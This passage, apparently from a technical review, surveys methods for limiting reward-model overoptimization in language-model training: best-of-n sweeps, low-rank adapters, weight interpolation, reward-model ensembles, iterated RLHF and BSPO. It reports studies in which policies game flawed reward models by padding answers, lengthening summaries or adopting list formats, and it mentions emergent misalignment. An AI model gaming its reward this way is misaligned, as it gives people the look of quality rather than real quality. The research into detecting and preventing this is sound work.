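A large value means that many responses score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, although Kwa and colleagues used the term for unbounded rewards with extreme outliers. The method then sets $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a setting. As α approaches 1, selection works like soft best-of-n, and as it approaches 2, it works like InferenceTimePessimism. Their analysis suggests that aggressive selection is worth the risk when high scores are rare, but that more cautious selection is better when they are common.

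In tests with up to 1,024 draws per prompt, performance often declined at large n for best-of-n and its soft version, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws, and developers still have to choose $\kappa_0$, $K$ and the overall strength of selection.

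Best-of-Tails needs no true rewards when it answers a prompt, which avoids the expense of labeling but also limits the method. Two reward models can produce identical sets of scores for a prompt even if one ranks the top responses correctly and the other ranks them backward. Best-of-Tails would treat both models the same way, because distinguishing them requires labels.

### A cheap test before training

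A best-of-n sweep can expose a bad reward model before anyone trains against it. The developer draws a pool of, say, 1,000 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and scores them all. One pool is enough for every n up to its size. If the responses are in ascending order of proxy reward and there are no ties, the one in position $i$ of a pool of $N$ wins a random draw of n with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

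Averaging trusted labels with these weights gives the whole curve. If quality already falls at n = 8, the reward model is probably not worth a training run.

A good best-of-n result is weaker evidence about training. Gao and colleagues found that gold and proxy scores were related in similar ways under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the proxy reward at which a best-of-n sweep peaks is a reasonable point to start checking a PPO run more closely. But early in training, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold score, and its gold score later peaked higher. The KL at the peak doesn't carry over to PPO, because each PPO step builds on the last.

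Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the distances between them as well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

How well the reward model matches the policy also matters. In PPO experiments for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, all the decent reward models led to similarly good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. A sweep can't detect these problems reliably, because it tests only responses that the reference model already generates.

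### Training the model on its own best samples

Developers can train the model to imitate best-of-n, which avoids drawing n samples for every prompt. According to Aminian and colleagues, Meta did this when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs. Hsu and colleagues describe other versions that train the model to match the whole best-of-n distribution.

The trained model needs only one draw per response, but n is no longer adjustable, so if it turns out to be too large, the developer has to go back to an earlier model. Repeating the process also makes KL grow linearly with the number of rounds, though it grows only logarithmically with n. If a model imitates best-of-100 perfectly, the best of 100 of its responses is equivalent to the best of 10,000 from the original. With the same reward model throughout, $k$ rounds amount to best-of-$100^k$, and each round after the first adds 4.6 nats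 of KL.

If quality peaks at n = 100, the first round reaches the peak. By the curve from Gao and colleagues, 74% of that gain remains after the second round and 22% after the third, and the fourth leaves the model worse than at the start. The last two rounds are far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the curve, so the exact figures are uncertain. Real imitation is also imperfect, and a fine-tuned model may write responses that the original would almost never have produced and that the reward model never scored.

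## Low-rank adapters and weight averaging as limits on training

A developer can also use low-rank adapters to restrict how training changes the weights, or weight averaging to undo part of the change afterward. Adapters often slow a policy's drift from the reference model, but nobody has shown that they make over-training harmless. Averaging lets a developer pull back an over-trained model, provided someone can tell how much change is too much.

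### What an adapter can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training changes:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank $r = 16$, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as $W$. At rank 1 they contain 8,192. The constant α scales the product $BA$. Most implementations start $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the reference model.

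$A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. At rank 1, this change always lies along the same line, although its size and sign depend on the input. The rank therefore limits the directions the change can take, but not its size, because doubling every entry of $B$ doubles the change without affecting the rank.

Even limiting the size of a weight change would not limit how much the model's behavior changes. In its last layer, a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row of weights and a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. Suppose $h$ has 4,096 entries of typical size 1, so its length is 64, and training adds a vector of length 0.1 to one token's row. If the added vector points in a random direction, the token's score changes by about 0.1 and its odds by about 10%. If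 it points along $h$, the score rises by 6.4 and the odds increase about 600-fold. Both changes have rank 1 and the same size. Gradient descent produces the second kind, because the gradient for that row points along $h$.

### Large effects from very small updates

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each number scaled a fixed pattern of change to the weights, and many layers shared the same numbers. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 in another group's runs, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of that gain. The model could probably already do much of the reasoning, and the update made it do so more often.

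*Model organisms for emergent misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter can induce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines whether this effect is robust, compares a rank-1 adapter with an α of 256 and a rank-32 adapter with an α of 64. The usual scaling by $\alpha/r$ multiplies $BA$ by 256 in the rank-1 adapter and by 2 in the rank-32 adapter.

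Even a rank-1 adapter probably has room to learn labelers' mistakes along with their preferences. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each, provides at most 320,000 bits of information, one for each answer marked right or wrong. By the same reasoning, the 65,000 comparisons in the summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues provide at most 65,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters.

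### Preference training at rank 8

In the most relevant experiment, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO and a learned reward model, adding rank-8 adapters to the attention layers only. Language models, instead of humans, then compared the trained model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

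| Training | KL penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 37.0% |
| PPO on all weights | yes | 46.7% |
| PPO with rank-8 adapters | yes | 47.5% |
| PPO with rank-8 adapters | no | 48.2% |

Removing the penalty did no harm in these runs. The table gives the adapter results after 100 steps; by step 180, KL from the reference model was about six times as high without the penalty as with the standard one, but the win rate was still 47% to 49%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapter itself acts as a restraint.

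The win rate still peaked when they plotted checkpoints from many runs by KL. It rose sharply, was highest between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response), and then fell, so they recommend stopping early. The adapters didn't clearly delay the peak either. The adapter runs improved until about step 100, and the developers of the model trained on all weights had found the best results between 20 and 80 of their steps, which correspond to about 40 to 160 adapter steps.

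Training with adapters may have had milder side effects than training all weights. When the models wrote short biographies, 39.7% of the supervised model's factual claims were correct, compared with 38.4% after PPO with adapters and no penalty, and 34.5% after PPO on all weights. However, both PPO models made many more claims than the supervised one.

Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to run PPO on all weights without a penalty, the comparison that would settle the question. At a fixed rank, reducing the scale α from 64 to 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

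### Higher ranks and drift

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) varied the adapter rank in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. KL grew with rank in all three, and was roughly ten times as high at ranks of 64 or more as at ranks of 16 or less. On the smallest model, they also compared a rank-16 adapter with training all the weights. Without a KL penalty, the reward fell to zero with full training but stayed just below 4 with the adapter. With a penalty, full training reached a reward of 3.

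This is the best evidence that an adapter can limit over-training, but part of the difference may come from the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that adapters work best with a learning rate about ten times that for full training. If Rottman and colleagues used their standard rate for all four runs, it was too low for the adapter or too high for the full model. A slower run will look safer at step 300 even if it later over-trains just as much. Rottman and colleagues also used only one random seed.

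Their theory doesn't give adapters a fixed limit on drift either. For a simplified one-layer model, they derive an upper bound on KL in terms of

$$C\,(2\sqrt r + \sqrt d + \sqrt k)^2$$

where $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix and $C$ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, going from rank 4 to rank 128 increases the squared term by only 30%. Doubling the number of steps more than doubles $C$. A bound like this can explain why a low-rank policy drifts more slowly, but not why it would ever stop.

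*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, November 2026) reported a much larger effect of rank. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Accuracy was between 73% and 79% at every rank they tested from 1 to 64, then dropped to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches made the problem worse, and accuracy at rank 64 also collapsed when they doubled the batch size.

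Full training has no rank limit, yet it performed comparably to two other kinds of adapter that stayed stable, so too much freedom can't fully explain the collapse. In the collapsed runs, most of the change lay in a few directions, despite the high nominal rank. Thinking Machines saw no collapse with the same base model and problems from the same collection, after tuning the learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the different results to the combination of batch size, schedule and run length. A rank that was safe in one project may therefore fail in another.

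None of these experiments isolates the effect of rank on overoptimization. The 2026 studies and Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning runs all rewarded checkable answers, so the proxy and true rewards were nearly the same. No published study seems to vary rank while tracking a gold reward past its peak. Such a study would need to tune the learning rate for each rank and plot the gold reward against KL. If the curves for different ranks coincided, a low rank would be another form of early stopping, as the KL penalty was for Gao and colleagues. If lower ranks lost less gold reward at the same KL, they would offer protection beyond early stopping. Barla and colleagues build PEPO from low-rank adapters, but it relies on disagreement between the adapters, rather than their low rank, to guard against overoptimization.

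Adapters seem to tolerate errors in the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full training on mathematics and performed well over a wider range of learning rates. This makes the learning rate easier to choose, but doesn't show that an adapter can safely train for longer.

### Forgetting

Over-training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover. Biderman, Portes and colleagues measured this in supervised training on code and mathematics (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). They tuned the learning rate for each method, trained Llama-2-7B for up to 16 epochs, and tested how much common-sense reasoning and general science it kept. After training on coding instructions, the average score on these tests was 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.

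The lower-rank adapters protected against forgetting but learned less. After four epochs, the rank-64 model solved 42% of a set of programming problems and a rank-16 model 36%, while full training reached 50% at its best. Rank 256 matched full training on these problems and still forgot less. In mathematics, however, a rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full training (0.567 against 0.559 after 16 epochs). Forgetting tended to get worse with longer training. Biderman and colleagues describe rank as a way to trade learning against forgetting, so it is another setting to choose, much like β.

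*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forget less even when they fit the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain the protection. But with a large learning rate, an adapter can forget more than a fully trained model. Both studies used supervised data. A policy that keeps its old abilities can still exploit a flaw in its reward model, for example by writing answers that are too long.

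### Limited capacity and the pull of length

A restriction on training might even favor crude shortcuts. Rafailov and colleagues tested how far response length explained what DPO had learned. Using each trained policy's responses to held-out prompts, they fitted a line predicting the log-ratio between policy and reference model from length alone. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. At every model size, it explained more when the KL budget was tighter.

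One hypothesis is that a policy whose capacity is limited, by small model size or a tight KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length. That would fit the almost immediate decline of the 1-billion-parameter model. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but quality still peaked and then fell.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* similarly hypothesizes that because LoRA has limited room to build task-specific features, it may instead amplify broad features the model already has. In preference training, such a feature could be length, confidence or flattery.

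Neither hypothesis shows that low-rank adapters exploit length more. Rafailov and colleagues varied model size and β, not rank, and an adapter on a large model can still use all of that model's features. Length can also explain a large share of the variance in the log-ratio and still have a small effect. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 1 nat and length explains 60% of the variance, length accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.8 nats. If the standard deviation is 20 nats and length explains 30%, length accounts for about 11 nats. The first policy, which is more tightly constrained, depends more on length but may write only slightly longer answers. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a restricted policy learns the useful part of the reward first, and developers who use low ranks should watch response length as closely as anyone else.

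### Mixing the trained and starting weights

An adapter's restraint is in place before training begins. Interpolation lets the developer decide afterward. If $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the list of all the reference model's weights and $\theta$ the list of the trained model's, the mixed model is

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\,\theta$$

A mixing weight λ of 0 gives the reference model and 1 gives the trained model. With an adapter, the developer only has to multiply $BA$ by λ. Trying another value takes seconds and requires no training, and the mixed model needs no more compute to run than the original.

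In an ideal case, λ has the same effect as changing the KL penalty after the run. Suppose log-probabilities change in proportion to the weights, apart from the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one. The mixed policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^{\lambda}$. If the trained policy is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, substituting it gives

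$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\lambda r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the solution with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. When rewards are normally distributed, KL shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^2$ and distance in proportion to $\lambda$. The table applies this to a run that stopped at twice the peak distance. Retained gain is calculated with the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning.

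| Mixing weight λ | Equivalent penalty coefficient | KL, as a share of the trained model's | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | 100% | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.33β | 56% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2β | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 4β | 6% | 0.85 |

Any λ from about 0.3 to 0.74 would keep at least 90% of the peak gain, so even a rough choice would repair most of the damage.

Developers also interpolate between the starting and trained weights to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of general abilities during preference training, because the starting weights still support those abilities. WARP, a method from 2024, moves the trained weights partway back toward the starting weights after each round and begins the next round from the result. The distance from the original model can still grow over successive rounds because each round keeps some of its changes.

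### When interpolation fails

Real networks are not linear in their weights, so mixing the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. A tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = b = -1$. Averaging the weights gives $a = b = 0$, and the output is always zero. Two adapters that make the same change to the model, but with opposite signs in both $A$ and $B$, cancel in the same way. Averaging the products $BA$ instead of the separate matrices avoids this. Mixing a model with its own starting point is usually safer, but less so after a long run or one with a high learning rate.

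Interpolation also shrinks good and bad changes together. Suppose early training improves a model by 10 points and later training adds an exploit that makes it 10 points worse, so the final model has gained nothing. If the benefit grows in proportion to λ and the harm in proportion to λ², the mixed model gains $10\lambda - 10\lambda^2$ points, which peaks at 2.5 when λ is 0.5. If the harm also grew in proportion to λ, no mixture would be better than the starting model. A checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared would have kept all 10 points. Interpolation is therefore a poor substitute for saving checkpoints, but a developer can apply it to any checkpoint.

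### Averaging along the run

A developer can also average checkpoints saved throughout a run, instead of only the first and last, to smooth out random fluctuations between them. If the weights move steadily in one direction, the average of evenly spaced checkpoints, including the start, lies halfway between the starting weights and the latest checkpoint. The average therefore reaches the distance at which performance peaks only after the run has gone twice that far. This delays the decline, but the average will still pass the peak if the run continues long enough.

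Fu and Xue average policies to prevent the decline they saw in the third round of ordinary DPO, when each round's policy became the reference model for the next. Their method, TPMM-DPO, builds each new reference model as a weighted average of the policies from all earlier rounds, including the starting model. It learns the averaging weights from the preference pairs and adds a bonus for spreading them out, because otherwise nearly all the weight goes to one checkpoint. GPT-4.1-nano compared each policy with the starting model, and the reward model that labeled the training pairs provided the gold scores.

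| Reference for the next round | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Gold score, round 2 | Gold score, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 0.621 | 0.589 |
| Simple average | 62.4% | 63.7% | 0.643 | 0.629 |
| Learned average | 62.9% | 68.4% | 0.671 | 0.681 |

With the learned average, quality no longer declined over these three rounds. With the simple average, the third round helped by one measure but not the other. The gold scores aren't an independent check, but GPT-4.1-nano is a separate judge. Quality with the learned average was still rising in the last round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after quality peaks.

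The method's performance also depends on how many labels are reversed, which was 10% in the results above. With 30% reversed, the learned average still improved in the third round, from 57.4% to 58.9%. With 70% reversed, it fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, although ordinary DPO fell further. With no labels reversed, even ordinary DPO was still improving in the third round.

Fu and Xue average only the reference model and use the last policy as the final model, so their results are not evidence that an average of checkpoints would be a better final model.

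### What the mixing weight still requires

Choosing the mixing weight λ still requires measuring quality. The proxy reward is unsuitable for this because, in an over-trained model, it is usually highest near λ = 1. A preference loss has a similar weakness, since it is lowest for the mixture that best separates the labeled pairs, regardless of what the model writes in practice.

Measuring KL at each λ takes little compute and no labels. If KL falls to about a quarter at λ = 0.5, the mixture is behaving roughly as the simple theory predicts. If it barely changes or rises, the path between the two models is irregular, and the developer should check the mixed model's responses before trusting it. KL doesn't show where quality peaks, but a developer who already knows a safe KL can reach it by adjusting λ without retraining.

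People or a trusted judge have to compare fresh responses to find that out. One useful test compares the halfway model (λ = 0.5) with the trained model (λ = 1). If the halfway model wins, training went too far along this line, and smaller values of λ are worth testing. If the trained model wins, the best λ is probably above 0.5, though an earlier checkpoint could still be better than either model.

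## Reward-model ensembles and fresh labels

Limiting how far the policy moves does not correct the reward. Developers can also improve the reward itself by scoring each response with several reward models or by collecting new labels on the current policy's responses. The policy can then move further before quality falls. A related method keeps the reward model unchanged and steers the policy away from text unlike the preference data.

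### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. The simplest way to combine their scores is to average them. Two more cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\min} = \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

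Here $k$ is the number of models, $\bar r$ is their average score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the variance. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same question, one concise and correct, the other padded with repetition.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
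| Padded | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.08 |

The padded answer has the higher mean score because model 1 overrates it by more than the other two models' scores can offset. The concise answer wins under both the minimum and the penalty. With a λ of 0.1, however, the padded answer would win under the penalty, by 1.06 to 1.00. The minimum doesn't require choosing λ, but a single model that scores a good answer too low can cause it to be rejected.

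The scores also have to be on a common scale. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, a reward model fits its data equally well if it adds 5 to every score for a prompt. The ensemble's minimum score would then almost never come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

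### Ensembles with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter gold model described earlier. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels. Most of their ensembles had five reward models with 44 million parameters each.

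They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. At that point, the ensembles' gold scores exceeded the single reward models' average by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. Some single models' scores had already started to fall, so the gain reflects a smaller decline as well as better selection. With noisy labels, the ensemble's gold score also declined at large n when it used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

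Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty to them with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that quality fell.

Coste and colleagues also extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, with noisy labels and the small penalty, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and four models did about as well as five. A developer couldn't have got the same protection by using validation loss to pick a single model in advance. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

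These results are encouraging, but the noise was unusually easy for an ensemble to handle because randomly reversed labels have no pattern that would lead every model to make the same mistake. Human labelers often make consistent mistakes, such as preferring a longer answer because it looks more thorough.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining run. They graded the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

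In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the starting model's summaries. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models had different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. The table shows the larger model's average score for summarization policies trained with the smallest reward models. The ensembles again used averaged scores. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and a lower KL coefficient let the policy move further from its starting point.

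| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble produced policies far worse than the most tightly restrained ones. The pretraining ensemble's policy was still slightly better than those, but it kept only about a quarter of the improvement it had at 0.03. With reward models of 770 million parameters, lowering the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced quality for the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble but raised it for the pretraining ensemble, whose greater diversity had moved the peak to a lower coefficient.

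The grader may have made the ensembles look better than they were, because it was trained on the same preferences. When the grader was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, there were more cases in which win rates fell as KL grew.

All the reward models shared some failures. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, about half did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A cautious rule for combining scores can't prevent these shared failures. If the three models in the earlier example give a bad answer scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all rank it above the concise answer.

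Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near their training examples but underestimate it further away, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In their experiments, averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, or better.

### What makes reward models differ

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representation of text, and a new fine-tuning seed changes only the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. Pretraining each model with a different seed varies the network's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from, so the models may rely on different features. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if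 they didn't, although they were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. Whether or not the models in an ensemble share a pretraining run, they learn from the same labels and can pick up the same bias.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors cost. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

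$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The effective size $J_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of independent models that would perform as well as the ensemble. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to 1.96. $J_{\mathrm{eff}}$ never exceeds 1/ρ, however many models the developer adds. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on the accuracy of a group of models with correlated errors.

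For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score overstates the quality of the selected response by at most about $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Dividing $v$ by 1.67 therefore allows $\log n$ to be 1.67 times as large under the same limit, so an ensemble could choose among about 2,150 responses with the limit that a single model has at n = 100. This is a worst-case limit for sampling from a fixed model, so it doesn't show where quality peaks, but it does show how quickly correlation reduces the benefit of an ensemble.

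Disagreement among the reward models can't reveal the part of the error they all share. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every model overrated it by one point more, the scores would not change. Detecting a shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble.

Even reward models from different developers may not differ enough to prevent exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged each solution, and the reward was their average confidence that it was good. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. Exploitation was easier because the reward averaged the judgments instead of taking the lowest, and because one of the four judges was the model being trained.

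An ensemble needs no extra labels, but five reward models take five times as much computation to train and to run on every response. Most developers couldn't afford to pretrain five large models just for this purpose. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less computation: several scoring layers on one shared network, several low-rank adapters, or a single reward model whose weights are the average of several others'. In one comparison it cites, adapters guarded against reward hacking better than separate scoring layers. All these designs share most of their weights or their pretraining, so they lose some of the diversity that makes ensembles useful.

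### Repeated rounds of labeling

New labels can correct an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares, provided the labelers don't share it too. In each round of iterated RLHF, labelers compare responses from the current policy, then developers retrain the reward model and optimize a policy against it. If the first policy learns to pad its answers, the next comparisons include padded answers, and the new reward model can learn that labelers dislike them.

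Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, published in May 2025. The gold model from Coste and colleagues' study labeled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each round included 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty, and most configurations had eight random seeds. The researchers varied three choices:

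| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward | latest reward model; mean or minimum of all so far; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy for each round | original supervised model; previous round's policy; a mixture of earlier weights |

Pooling all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the supervised model. In the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at those distances under all three ways of handling the data, as long as each round restarted from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

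The reward models trained on only the latest data learned from the same number of comparisons in every round, so more data can't explain why they became more robust. The source of the responses had changed, which supports the view that poor coverage causes much of the decline. The explanation for the pooled results is less certain, because pooling also quadrupled the amount of data by the fourth round. A single round with 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's responses would have separated the effect of more data from that of new responses. The first round was also a weak baseline, because its 1,000 comparisons were fewer than the about 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to clearly beat chance.

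When the models were small, combining reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using only the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of their scores gave results close to those from pooled data.

### Where each round should start

Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice because it discards whatever the last policy learned to exploit, while the reward model keeps what it learned from the new labels. Runs that continued from the previous policy accumulated errors. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, which left later rounds less to learn from.

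Restarting makes each policy relearn everything useful from scratch, so a policy that needs more than one round of training to reach its best never reaches it. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started some rounds from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights. Quality then improved steadily, and more with the larger reward model, but it stayed below what restarting achieved. Mixing also didn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

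Iterated RLHF with restarts and pooled data does fairly well on all three measures of graceful failure. Later rounds kept more of their gains at large distances, did so over a wider range of KL, and avoided the first round's collapse. An extra round was also unlikely to do much harm, because quality leveled off rather than declining. If each round continues from the last policy, a developer who overshoots once may lose most of that protection.

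The main drawback is the need for new labels. This experiment used only 4,000 in total, but people would have to supply a new batch before each round, and a project with a larger model might need many more. Pooling the labels also makes each reward model take longer to train than the last. The computation was modest here because the models were small. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 GPU, plus about 18 hours to grade the results.

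### Online and offline training

Iterated RLHF updates its labels in large batches. Online preference training updates them more often, sometimes at every step, while offline training uses a fixed set of pairs. Tang and colleagues found that performance declined more with offline training than with online training.

"Online" training can mean training with fresh responses or with fresh labels, and only fresh labels add information about what people want. PPO with a fixed reward model is online in the first sense, because the policy keeps generating new responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a DPO policy trained on stored pairs beat an over-trained PPO policy 62% of the time. The new responses had only given PPO more opportunities to exploit its reward model.

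Fresh labels from a learned judge can also fail. Raychev and colleagues' online DPO run declined after its peak, and Fu and Xue's policy declined in its third round of relabeling. The benefit depends on labels staying accurate as the policy changes, which usually means hiring people or using a much stronger judge.

According to Wolf and colleagues, most studies of online and hybrid DPO have measured how many labels these methods need. Such studies are poor evidence about how long training can safely continue, because a method can produce a good policy from few labels and the policy can still get worse quickly with further training.

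### Keeping the policy within the data

Dai and colleagues introduced behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) at ICLR 2025, in the paper that compared DPO with PPO. BSPO changes the critic, the network PPO trains to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually get, and needs neither an ensemble nor new labels. If the policy picks a token that would be very unlikely at that point in the preference data, BSPO replaces the critic's estimate with a fixed value lower than any real response could earn.

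The reward model keeps its original language-model output alongside the new scoring layer so that it can predict how likely each token is. It is trained both to score the responses in the preference data and to predict them. In the example below, a token keeps its estimate only if its predicted probability is above 0.0001.

| Next token | Probability in the preference data | Usual estimate | Estimate under BSPO |
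|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.00001 | 4.0 | −15 |

Ordinary PPO would favor C, whose high estimate is probably an error. BSPO makes B the best choice without changing its value, whereas a KL penalty would discourage B too if the reference model rarely used it. BSPO's low value for C also lowers the estimates for earlier tokens that the policy is likely to follow with C.

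Dai and colleagues checked whether unlikely tokens identify responses that the reward model can't judge. They paired responses from PPO training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. When a response contained only tokens with enough support in the data, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs. When a response contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training.

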